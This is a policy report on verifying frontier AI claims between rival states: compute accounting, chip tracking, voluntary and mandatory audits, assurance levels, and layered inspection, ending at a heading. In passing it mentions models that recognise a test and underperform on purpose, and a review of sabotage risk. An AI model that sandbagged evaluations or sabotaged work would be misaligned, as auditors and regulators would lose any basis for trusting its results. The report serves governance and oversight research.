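# Verifying AI claims between rival states, and the limits of voluntary schemes

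## What countries claim about their AI and how a claim is checked

Verification means gathering evidence to judge whether another party's claim is true or its promise kept. Arms inspectors have done this for decades with missiles and uranium. Governments and companies now make claims about artificial intelligence that others would like to check in a similar way: that a new model passed its safety tests, that nobody in the country has trained a model above a certain size, or that a human approves every major military decision. Such a claim can rest on trust among allies or on the law within one country, but a rival may lie, and may also suspect that inspectors have come to spy. Most of the literature focuses on the United States and China, whose governments are now setting up a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China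 AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

The claims mostly concern frontier AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists, gives a common definition: highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day on many tasks. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by training. During training, thousands of specialised processors (AI chips) in data centres process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at each step. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference, and it uses much the same chips.

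Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and a copy fits on a few disks. Chips, however, fill buildings, draw a great deal of power and come from very few factories. By the Board's figure, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Proposals for checking AI therefore tend to start from computing. Looking inside the model would be more direct, but the Board judged that nobody can yet do this reliably enough to convince another party.

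### A promise to declare large training runs

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each promise to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party whose claim is at issue the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. In this example each state is both, since it makes its own declarations and checks the other's.

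An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that speed, reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for nine and a half months, or 30,000 chips for a little over three. Newer chips would take less time.

The promise leaves room for argument about what counts as one run. If A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, stops, and a month later trains the same weights with 6 × 10^25 more, that could be counted as one run or two. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and the London research centre VERTIC, stresses clear definitions because vague ones make cheating easier. It also says that a complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit. If large runs were banned,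 a single one would prove a violation, whereas under a duty to declare them, B must find the run, show that it passed the threshold, and show that it is missing from A's list.

### Five kinds of claim

Inspectors cannot check a goal as broad as keeping dangerous AI under control. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, treats translating such goals into concrete, checkable claims as a task in itself. The claims fall into about five kinds.

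The simplest claims are about how many AI chips a country has and where they are. Inspectors can count the chips and leave cameras behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes chips whose rough location would be verified by how quickly they respond to servers in different parts of the world, though anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its response.

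Claims about the size of a training run, like those in the example, depend on that count. The owner keeps a record of what the chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and together they work out whether enough chip-time is left over for an undeclared run.

States may also make claims about which model a company is serving to its users. For example, a state might promise to release only models that have passed a review, or to share its best model with other countries. Baker and colleagues note that sending test questions to a public product proves little, because a dishonest operator might recognise the questions and fake the result, and a system that runs in private never receives them. Scher and Thiergart consider inference hard to monitor in general, because the verifier has to know about every running copy. One approach they find promising is to secure the model's weights so well that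 they cannot leave a data centre, then monitor that data centre closely.

According to Scher and Thiergart, verifying a claim about what a test found requires that the testers have the right model, that the process be secure for both sides, and that the test measure what it is supposed to measure. Secure hardware could help with the first two. Making sure the test measures the right thing is a scientific problem that would remain even if both states were perfectly honest.

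The last kind of claim is about how a system is used. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions similar limits, such as keeping AI out of nuclear systems, but leaves how to detect forbidden uses to future research. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they expect severe political barriers for detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

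### Correct and complete

Suppose country A declares four training runs this year and gives the size of each. Country B can check that the declarations are correct because it has named data centres, dates, logs and finished models to examine. It can pick a few stretches of a run at random and have someone recompute them to see whether the results match. It can also compare the declared work with the electricity the site used.

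Even if every figure is correct, A may have broken its promise by carrying out a fifth run that it did not declare. To rule that out, B has to establish that the declarations are complete, but A has nothing to hand over that would prove there was no other run. B can only search the places where one could have happened and report how thoroughly it searched.

Baker and colleagues separate the search for undeclared work on chips that B knows about from the search for chips that B does not know about. Finding undeclared work on known chips requires accounting for how their time was used. A declared site with 50,000 H100s has about 18 million chip-days in a year. If the records account for nine tenths of them, the remaining 1.8 million are too few for a 10^26 run. But two such sites would leave about 3.6 million unexplained, which is enough, so B has to account for chip use across the whole country.

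Unknown chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. The 10,000 chips in the example are about one in two thousand of these. Epoch's public catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the total, although its compilers focused on large, visible sites, and a government with spies and better satellites would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, so an undeclared run of the size in the example could be right at that limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, all below the limit, could carry out one training run together.

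A partial answer is to track chips from the factory and rely less on finding buildings. If every new chip were tracked from manufacture, B would have to search only for those A already had when the agreement began, though that would still mean searching through millions of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of computing into three tasks, and they expect finding hidden capacity to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They also find that existing proposals focus more on policing known sites. Technical work can have the same emphasis. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to record the traffic in and out of a data centre but excludes undeclared computing from its scope.

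Baker and colleagues rate a scheme by its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat needs only one gap. If inspectors would catch a falsified log nine times in ten but a hidden site only one time in ten, the state will build the hidden site, and the scheme will catch about one violation in ten. This rule of thumb doesn't account for several small violations of different kinds, which could add up to a large one.

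Nuclear inspectors also assess whether declarations are correct and complete, and their results show the same gap. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 137 states that year under both a full inspection agreement and an additional protocol that widens its access. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For 61, it could conclude this only about the declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was any other. A pending evaluation does not mean the agency suspects a state of hiding material, but it does mean the agency could not yet confirm that these declarations were complete, despite unusually wide access and half a century of inspection experience.

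### From a meter reading to a response

Monitoring is the collection of information, such as power meter readings that show a jump in March at country A's data centre. Verification, as UNIDIR uses the word, is the larger process in which analysts compare those readings with declarations, inspectors' notes and satellite pictures to judge whether A has complied.

The judgement is a step of its own, and partly a political one. Imagine that A left a run off its list because, by its own account, the run took 9 × 10^25 operations. B's analysts put it at 1.1 × 10^26, give or take a fifth. Their range covers A's figure, and it also covers a clear breach. B's government has to decide what to make of this, and its answer will depend on how it already regards A. UNIDIR's test is whether a system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to do something about it;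 complete certainty is out of reach, and what counts as significant varies with how far the parties trust each other. The degree of certainty that a government will accept before it signs, and while it stays in, is what negotiators mean by adequate verification. (Auditors who review AI companies have a related scale, assurance levels, for how much deception an audit could detect.)

Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, describes the next step, enforcement, as a range of measures from technical or legal help for a state that is struggling to comply to public shaming, loss of privileges and sanctions. No authority above states can impose these measures. The IAEA refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both hold a veto, so enforcement of an agreement between them would depend on what the injured side chose to do.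 For an unclear finding like the one above, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the one site, demanding closer inspection there, calling for a temporary shutdown, and only then imposing partial penalties. They mostly keep enforcement separate from verification, but some proposed hardware would combine the two, since a chip that blocks forbidden work would both enforce the rule and show that it was being followed.

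### What stands in the way

Unequal incentives are a problem even before anyone designs an inspection. A state that holds back while its rival cheats may end up weaker and no safer, and Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both the United States and China have already retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. The same promise would also burden the two sides differently. In the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, only 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips are attributable to China. The side with more chips would probably have to declare more runs and so reveal more, while the side with fewer would put its weakness on record and might gain more from one hidden run. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the new US-China talks as vulnerable to such worries about intent, access and verification.

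Even a government that intends to comply has national security reasons to keep inspectors out. A data centre that trains commercial models may also work for the armed forces. A rival could use a list of such sites to choose targets, and could hide a back door in a monitoring device it helped to design. UNIDIR notes that states that distrust each other want very thorough checks but are also the most anxious to limit intrusion into their own military affairs. Rivals can still agree to some disclosure. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

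Secrecy is the obstacle most specific to AI. The best evidence that a training run had its declared size is the run itself, including the code, data and weights that a competitor would most like to steal. The Board describes a transparency-security trade-off, in which even basic facts such as location or computing capacity might reveal strategically sensitive information. Arms inspectors have long used a compromise called managed access. The host may cover equipment or switch off certain computers, provided that the inspectors can still see what is relevant to the treaty.

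For AI, the hoped-for equivalent is hardware that examines the computation and releases only a verdict, for instance that a run stayed below 10^26 operations. How soon that could work between hostile states is disputed. Estimates the Board gathered for its 2025 brief range from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to "total impossibility". The brief does not say who holds which view, or how many do. The Board's expert roundtable included Baker, Harack, Scher and Trager, whose own papers lean towards the optimistic end of that range. But Baker and colleagues concede that, until research has made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around checks built into or attached to chips.

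## The case for voluntary outside review and why it stops at a rival's border

Independent bodies already examine some frontier AI models, nearly always because the developer invited them. The developer decides what they see and need not ask them back. The practice is still worth building on, because a review can start as soon as two parties sign a contract, whereas a treaty between rivals could take years to negotiate and may never be agreed. The contract can also protect trade secrets. Each review produces test methods and gives people experience that any future inspectorate would need.

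*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in the most detail. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. The paper argues that publishing more information cannot settle whether a company's safety claims are true, because many of the details should stay confidential and only an expert can interpret them. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Businesses already do this in mergers, where a "clean team" studies the target company's secrets but stays out of any decision in which those secrets would give the buyer an unfair advantage.

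AI reviewers could work in a similar way, on the company's premises or on devices it monitors. Software can also help protect confidential material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, have tried a system called PySyft on Nvidia chips that seal off data during processing. Each side could protect its own material during the test, but they have so far run it only on small models that are not in commercial use.

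Companies could have a financial reason to accept audits even without a law. Manufacturers buy safety certificates from Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, because customers avoid products without them. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers, investors and government purchasers to create similar demand for AI audits. They would leave most audits to private auditors under public supervision, since governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists.

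### What companies have agreed to so far

In September 2023 the White House (2023) announced that eight more AI companies had promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish policies on their models' severe risks and on when they would hold a model back. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. Under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, companies answer a questionnaire about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. These schemes all depend on what companies choose to report, and none gives an outsider the right to enter a data centre or examine a model.

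Testing agreements with governments go further, because officials can use the model themselves, often before release. OpenAI and Anthropic reached such agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, after the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*. The British institute also tests models before release. In a few cases the two institutes have seen more than an ordinary customer would, including internal documents and a model's written reasoning.

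The White House then drew up a broader voluntary framework for testing new models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that might take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was final but still unpublished. If the Chinese government hears that an American model has passed, it therefore has no way of knowing what the tests were.

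The newest American scheme is an accord that Donald Trump signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

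Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside reviews of AI companies as of December 2025 and found them limited. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. They worked under private contracts, and developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Company reports sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them. Reviews covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated it without inviting anyone back. There were better examples, such as a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

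### Four levels of assurance

A few weeks of testing cannot support the same conclusion as years of unrestricted inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), graded by how confident an auditor can be and, ultimately, by how much deception the audit could withstand.

At AAL-1, auditors examine one system. They send it questions and read the answers, try several versions of it, and switch its safety filters on and off. They also see some internal documents and interview a few key staff. This can expose obvious gaps between a company's policy and its paperwork, as well as dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working code for a cyberattack. Otherwise, the auditors largely take the company at its word. They would miss abilities that take great skill to draw out, training runs that nobody mentioned, and intentional concealment.

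An AAL-2 audit examines the company as well as the model. Auditors get partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company used its chips, and the minutes of decisions. They rerun some of the company's tests and look for signs that a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose. They also compare the model they examined with the one customers use. The audit can catch negligence, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignored. But it relies on the samples being representative and the company not actively deceiving anyone, so it could miss a hidden training run or a sophisticated fraud.

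AAL-3 removes most of the limits on access. Auditors can study the weights of every model, follow major decisions as the company makes them, and look into anything that worries them. Someone other than the company pays them. If they can account for the company's computing, they should detect any large undisclosed training run and most attempts at concealment. They could still fail if someone has tampered with the monitoring equipment or the chips, or if several parties collude. AAL-3 also depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high.

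AAL-4 is for that sceptical party. Several teams with no shared dependencies inspect sites without notice. Logs reveal any tampering, chips supply signed evidence of what they ran, and inspectors take some chips apart to look for hidden changes. Employees can earn a reward for reporting unaccounted computing. These measures aim to catch even fairly small hidden training runs, and secret copies of a model with the safeguards removed, when the cheat is rich and determined. A cheat should succeed only by using an evasion technique the designers had never thought of or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

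Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" assurance and say it may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards. They think it would probably require government involvement, and perhaps security-cleared auditors from more than one country.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible now; early pilots done |
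| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if major investment began soon |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 if major investment began soon |

The later dates are conditional. Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose guesses, and they describe AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Late 2027 is also near the optimistic end of the estimates that the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected for comparable hardware.

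The top levels are so hard mostly because of the completeness problem described earlier. Switching off a safety feature takes a moment, and an employee could carry a model out of the building on a USB stick. Auditors at AAL-4 would have to show every day that nothing of this kind had happened.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even an honest and competent test is weak evidence about a product if the company has changed the product since. Companies regularly change a model's weights, standing instructions or safety filters, sometimes under the same product name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) asked in *Silent Updates* whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the model that answers users today.

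Two researchers studied nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One scored each company on 29 questions about topics such as versions, change logs and safety evaluations, using only public documents and ordinary customer access. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores. They also tried to trace each company's latest safety evaluation to the model currently on offer. To do this, they needed the exact name of the version tested, a way to access that version, and enough detail to repeat the evaluation.

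Seven of the nine published numerical safety measurements. One, Anthropic, named the exact version it had tested, but some of its figures came from internal versions that customers never use. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one evaluated.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how hard it is to match a safety report to the system in use. The company's forty-page report covers models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can select dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not link the two sets of names. DeepSeek used one name, deepseek-chat, for ten successive releases over nineteen months. More precise labels would help, but companies would still write them, and no public information ties a label to the weights and filters actually running.

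Companies can choose to let evaluators track which version of a model they are testing. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployed version by a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a different code. An evaluator can note the code and return to the same version later. Most companies don't offer such codes, and even with one, a rival would still want proof that Replicate's machines run the version it identifies.

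Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. An invited auditor with inside access could learn much more, and at AAL-2 is supposed to check this point. But a rival government reading the published results has only public documents and a customer account, as Abraham and Bucknall did. Contracts can also restrict how it uses the account. Six of the nine companies ban benchmarking outright or have broad rules against competitors that might cover it.

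DeepSeek, the only Chinese company in the sample, was not one of the six, but it scored zero on all seven questions about safety evaluations, as did Mistral of France. When DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, foreign experts can test the model without asking permission, but they learn nothing about the models it does not release.

### Why a rival could not rely on it

Suppose a developer in country A invites a respected auditor to review it, passes, and publishes the report. Country B's government must then decide whether it can safely hold back its own AI programme.

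B will first notice that the developer picked the system, the dates and the documents, and could have ended the arrangement when the questions became awkward. Access to a model can also disappear for ordinary business reasons. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a clause against competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. If B's policy depended on regular reviews, one cancelled contract could leave B without the information it relied on.

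The report also doesn't cover systems that the auditor never heard about. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-1 nor AAL-2 can detect an undisclosed training run. Better audits would fix this only for the company that volunteered. Even an AAL-4 audit covers only a company, but B wants to know about the whole country, including its military laboratories and every firm that stayed away. A secret government project has no customers or insurers to demand an audit. Some private companies have hardly any either. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc., an American developer that does not prioritize releasing products.

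Outside review also depends on who the auditor is. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the companies they audit pick and pay them, as investors in Enron and Wirecard learned. Brundage and colleagues want auditors paid in other ways to end this dependence, but an auditor without commercial ties can still be American or Chinese. Government testers are no more neutral. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts within the United States about the centre's independence. Beijing would hardly have trusted it even before that. Washington would likewise distrust a Chinese state institute, and each government would suspect a body based in a country allied with the other.

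A and B could each appoint a team, which is close to what AAL-4 involves. That would require an agreement between the two governments, and the developer could no longer choose its reviewers.

The law may keep a foreign team out anyway. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). To be sure of complying, it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The department later let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without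 a licence, according to Tech Policy Press.

Whether the government has this power is unsettled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer. But an auditor at the higher levels would need far more than answers, including the model's weights. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security, so a Chinese company would take a serious legal risk by opening its records to an American auditor.

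If a developer refuses a review, B can do little about it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company withholds access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. At home, the company could then lose customers or insurance. Between rivals, B can infer less from a refusal, because even an honest company has good reasons to keep a foreign government's experts away from its models. A state-funded developer also would not be hurt by losing customers.

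The most serious weakness is that A's government may help with the deception. Ordinary auditing is designed for cases where the company might lie and the state would punish it for lying. But if A's army wants a secret model, the state can order the developer to build it at an unlisted site, supply a false explanation for the missing chips, and forbid staff to talk. A reward for whistleblowers is much less attractive if claiming it means going to prison for espionage.

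Governments can also put strong pressure on a reluctant company. After Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled it a "supply chain risk", and lawsuits followed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Anthropic resisted in public, so B would have learned of the dispute from the newspapers, but B would probably not have heard about a company that quietly agreed.

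### What a compulsory audit would change

A law in country A could require every large developer to accept an audit. Some such rules already exist or are close. California has a frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state carries it out will matter far beyond its borders. Fortune (2026) noted in January that some readers of the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice think they imply a need for independent auditors. In June, OpenAI itself proposed a federal law that would require government testing before release and a yearly independent audit.

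Making review mandatory would address several of these weaknesses. The regulator would set the scope, and developers could no longer cancel a review when the questions became awkward or refuse one without penalty. Mandatory review would also help uncover undisclosed systems inside companies, provided that auditors could demand complete computing records and executives faced punishment for hiding anything.

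Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through OpenAI's proposal clause by clause and finds large gaps even for domestic use. The government's testers could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline the company could go ahead, so the rule's strength would depend on the agency's staffing. The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report was complete or what it had redacted. There are still no agreed ways to measure some of the gravest risks, such as loss of control over a model. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

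Even if country A fixed all of this, its audits would do little to convince country B, because the regulator belongs to A. Khan's remedy for excessive redaction is to file a complete, confidential version with the regulator, which makes sense within one country but leaves a foreign government with the redacted copy. The law would not admit B's experts or exempt them from export controls. It also could not stop A from excusing its own secret projects from audit or telling the regulator what to find.

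B might find it somewhat reassuring that a false report would now need the cooperation of more people, including auditors and civil servants, any of whom might expose it. How much this reassured B would depend on how freely those people could speak, which is likely to differ between the United States and China.

### The reply that it is a first rung

Most supporters of voluntary review don't claim it can settle matters between Washington and Beijing today. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, writes that the field is not starting from scratch but has "a long way to go", and describes pilot audits meant to take it "from 0 to 1". In the paper, he and his colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They want trials of the upper levels to begin soon so the methods are ready if the United States and China ever need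 them. They admit they have not addressed the cultural and political difficulties of extending audits to China, where outside assessment is much less common.

Nuclear inspection offers this argument some support. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to assess a country's nuclear programme and asked which could work for AI. Under one of them, states volunteer information they have no duty to declare, such as some trade in uranium ore, or report more often than they must. Krawec thinks AI companies could soon do something similar by publishing summaries of their computing use or detailed results of safety tests, and that the threat of legislation might encourage them. She rates the feasibility of this as medium, because it depends on the companies' consent. She rates a compulsory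 inventory of the hardware in each data centre as low, because no international body has the authority to demand one.

The IAEA can use volunteered information because it can compare it with compulsory declarations and its own inspectors' findings. AI has neither at the international level, so voluntary declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, are arguably a closer parallel.

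The argument that voluntary review is a first step towards inspection between rivals is strongest for techniques and people. A future inspectorate, whoever ran it, could use test suites, methods of accounting for computing, sealed test environments and experienced auditors. A record of honesty is harder to carry over. A company that has passed five friendly audits has given a rival little reason to expect it to be honest about a military project, since none of those audits would have looked for one.

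The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 is also large. Up to AAL-2, a developer can limit what auditors see, but at AAL-3 it must give auditors paid by someone else access to any system or decision for years. A company might voluntarily accept this from auditors in its own country in return for a large contract or protection from lawsuits. To accept it from a rival state's auditors, the company would need its government's permission, and the government would want to know what it was getting from the other side.

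## The case that rivals can verify each other through layered checks

In the optimistic view, a government that opened its data centres to a rival would get the same access in return and have several separate ways to catch the rival lying. Three reports make most of this case. Scher and Thiergart wrote theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that powerful AI built under current conditions would probably kill everyone. Baker and colleagues work mostly at RAND, an American research institute, and Harack and colleagues are a large group led from Oxford. All three reports conclude that rivals could verify many rules about AI if they wanted to and prepared early. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because Scher and Miles Brundage each helped write two of the three.

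Harack and colleagues base some of their optimism on a comparison with cyberweapons, which states have almost no hope of verifying. Anyone can build a cyberweapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. When they wrote in 2025, training an AI system of even middling significance cost at least tens of millions of dollars and required specialised chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

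### What the three reports find

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements considered | Locating AI chips; ruling out large training runs on known chips; confirming test results | Rules on models, data or code, where thousands of chips work for months | Sharing knowledge; sharing resources; pooling resources; preparing for emergencies; regulating AI |
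| Expected cheat | A well-funded state | A state whose chip makers and cloud companies may all collude with it | A state that cheats wherever it can get away with it |
| Political will | They assume a lot of it | They mostly set the question aside | They say nothing will work without it |
| Possible now | Site visits, chip counts and cameras | Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work | Joint projects; sharing, if the sender can tolerate some misuse |
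| Timetable | Years of research for most methods; under two years to design and test one attached monitor | No dates | Perhaps several months for attached devices; several years for new chip features |
| Still out of reach | Sorting innocent from forbidden chip work when a skilled state is hiding it | Technical checks that a determined state cannot get around | Detailed rules for AI in weapons |

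Harack and colleagues say that states could verify many AI agreements today, but these are mainly agreements on joint projects and on sharing knowledge or chips. They say that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, including any limit on training runs, but could after five years of serious effort. For a system that detects AI emergencies and responds to them, their answer after five years is only "maybe".

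These answers rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Developers can spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres matter too. Better algorithms may quickly raise what a given number of chips can do. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

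None of the three reports is as pessimistic in its assumptions about politics. Scher and Thiergart assume that key leaders are committed to an agreement. They also say that the United States might not need one for a while if export controls and good security kept other countries from getting frontier AI. The reports therefore describe what two willing governments could build.

Baker and colleagues have the narrowest scope. They leave out small projects, because checking those would require intruding on ordinary computers and taking much more precise measurements. That gap will matter more over time, since improving chips and algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a model of a given ability. They accept that no agreement could block a particular capability forever. Governments would instead use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that they could understand new abilities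 and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Letting inspectors in when the technology isn't ready

Much of the hardware in these proposals does not exist yet, or exists only in versions that a state could probably break. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often take its place. For example, until chips can report their own location securely, inspectors could visit each data centre to count the chips and look for tampering. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, says that states could start these inspections almost immediately, though they would need a tighter and more detailed agreement.

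Physical access can also help rule out large training runs. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The groups could still serve customers, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run. This would probably take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would have to make sure nobody added a cable after they left.

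A more convenient solution would be chips that can run models but cannot train them. MIRI notes a growing market for chips specialised for inference, but warns that a determined state might still train models on them. The chips would need to be designed to prevent training.

Inspectors could not keep re-examining millions of chips, so Harack and colleagues propose that they check all the hardware at a site once, return when the owner replaces something or the other side raises a suspicion, and otherwise take random samples. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips at a large site, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, though the inspectors would still have to recognise that it had been tampered with.

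A visitor can count chips but cannot see what they are computing. Re-running part of the recorded work would help, but it requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Access also replaces a technical problem with a political one, since the host has to let a rival's inspectors in. Harack and colleagues think this is easier for data centres than it was for missile bases, because a walk-through would reveal the layout, equipment and connections, which are roughly what the inspectors came to check. They advise governments not to build data centres next to advanced weapons, so that inspecting one does not expose the other.

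### Six layers

Baker and colleagues would combine several kinds of check. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could verify a whole agreement on its own. It must be able to show that a state's declarations are correct and complete, and that the declared work followed the rules. They propose six:

1. Security features built into AI chips, which record what the chips run.
2. Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work.
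3. Sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.
4. Whistleblower programmes, which give staff regular private contact with the verifier and perhaps a reward for reporting a violation.
5. Interviews, in which staff who are hiding something may contradict each other.
6. National intelligence, including spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations.

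The argument for combining several checks is that each depends on something different. A flaw in a chip's design could defeat the checks built into the chip, but it would not change how much electricity the chip draws or make an engineer less likely to report a violation. Someone who fooled the power sensors would still have to explain the network traffic. Intelligence agencies can also gather evidence without the other side's cooperation.

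Evading one layer can also make another more likely to work. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre under water to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, so the state would probably have to hire one of them, and its employees could talk. A state that secretly changed a chip's design would run a similar risk. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about such a change, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Large AI projects also have large staffs. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

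Arms control offers a precedent for accepting several imperfect checks. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union in 1988. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," Shultz said, but the treaty's "successive layers of procedures" were enough.

For now, states could set up only the last three of the six layers without long preparation, and even those would give only some assurance. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that little or no work was being done on most of the research problems behind the technical layers. They identified dedicated funding of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million announced the next year, some of it for purposes other than verification.

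### Why an imperfect check can still deter

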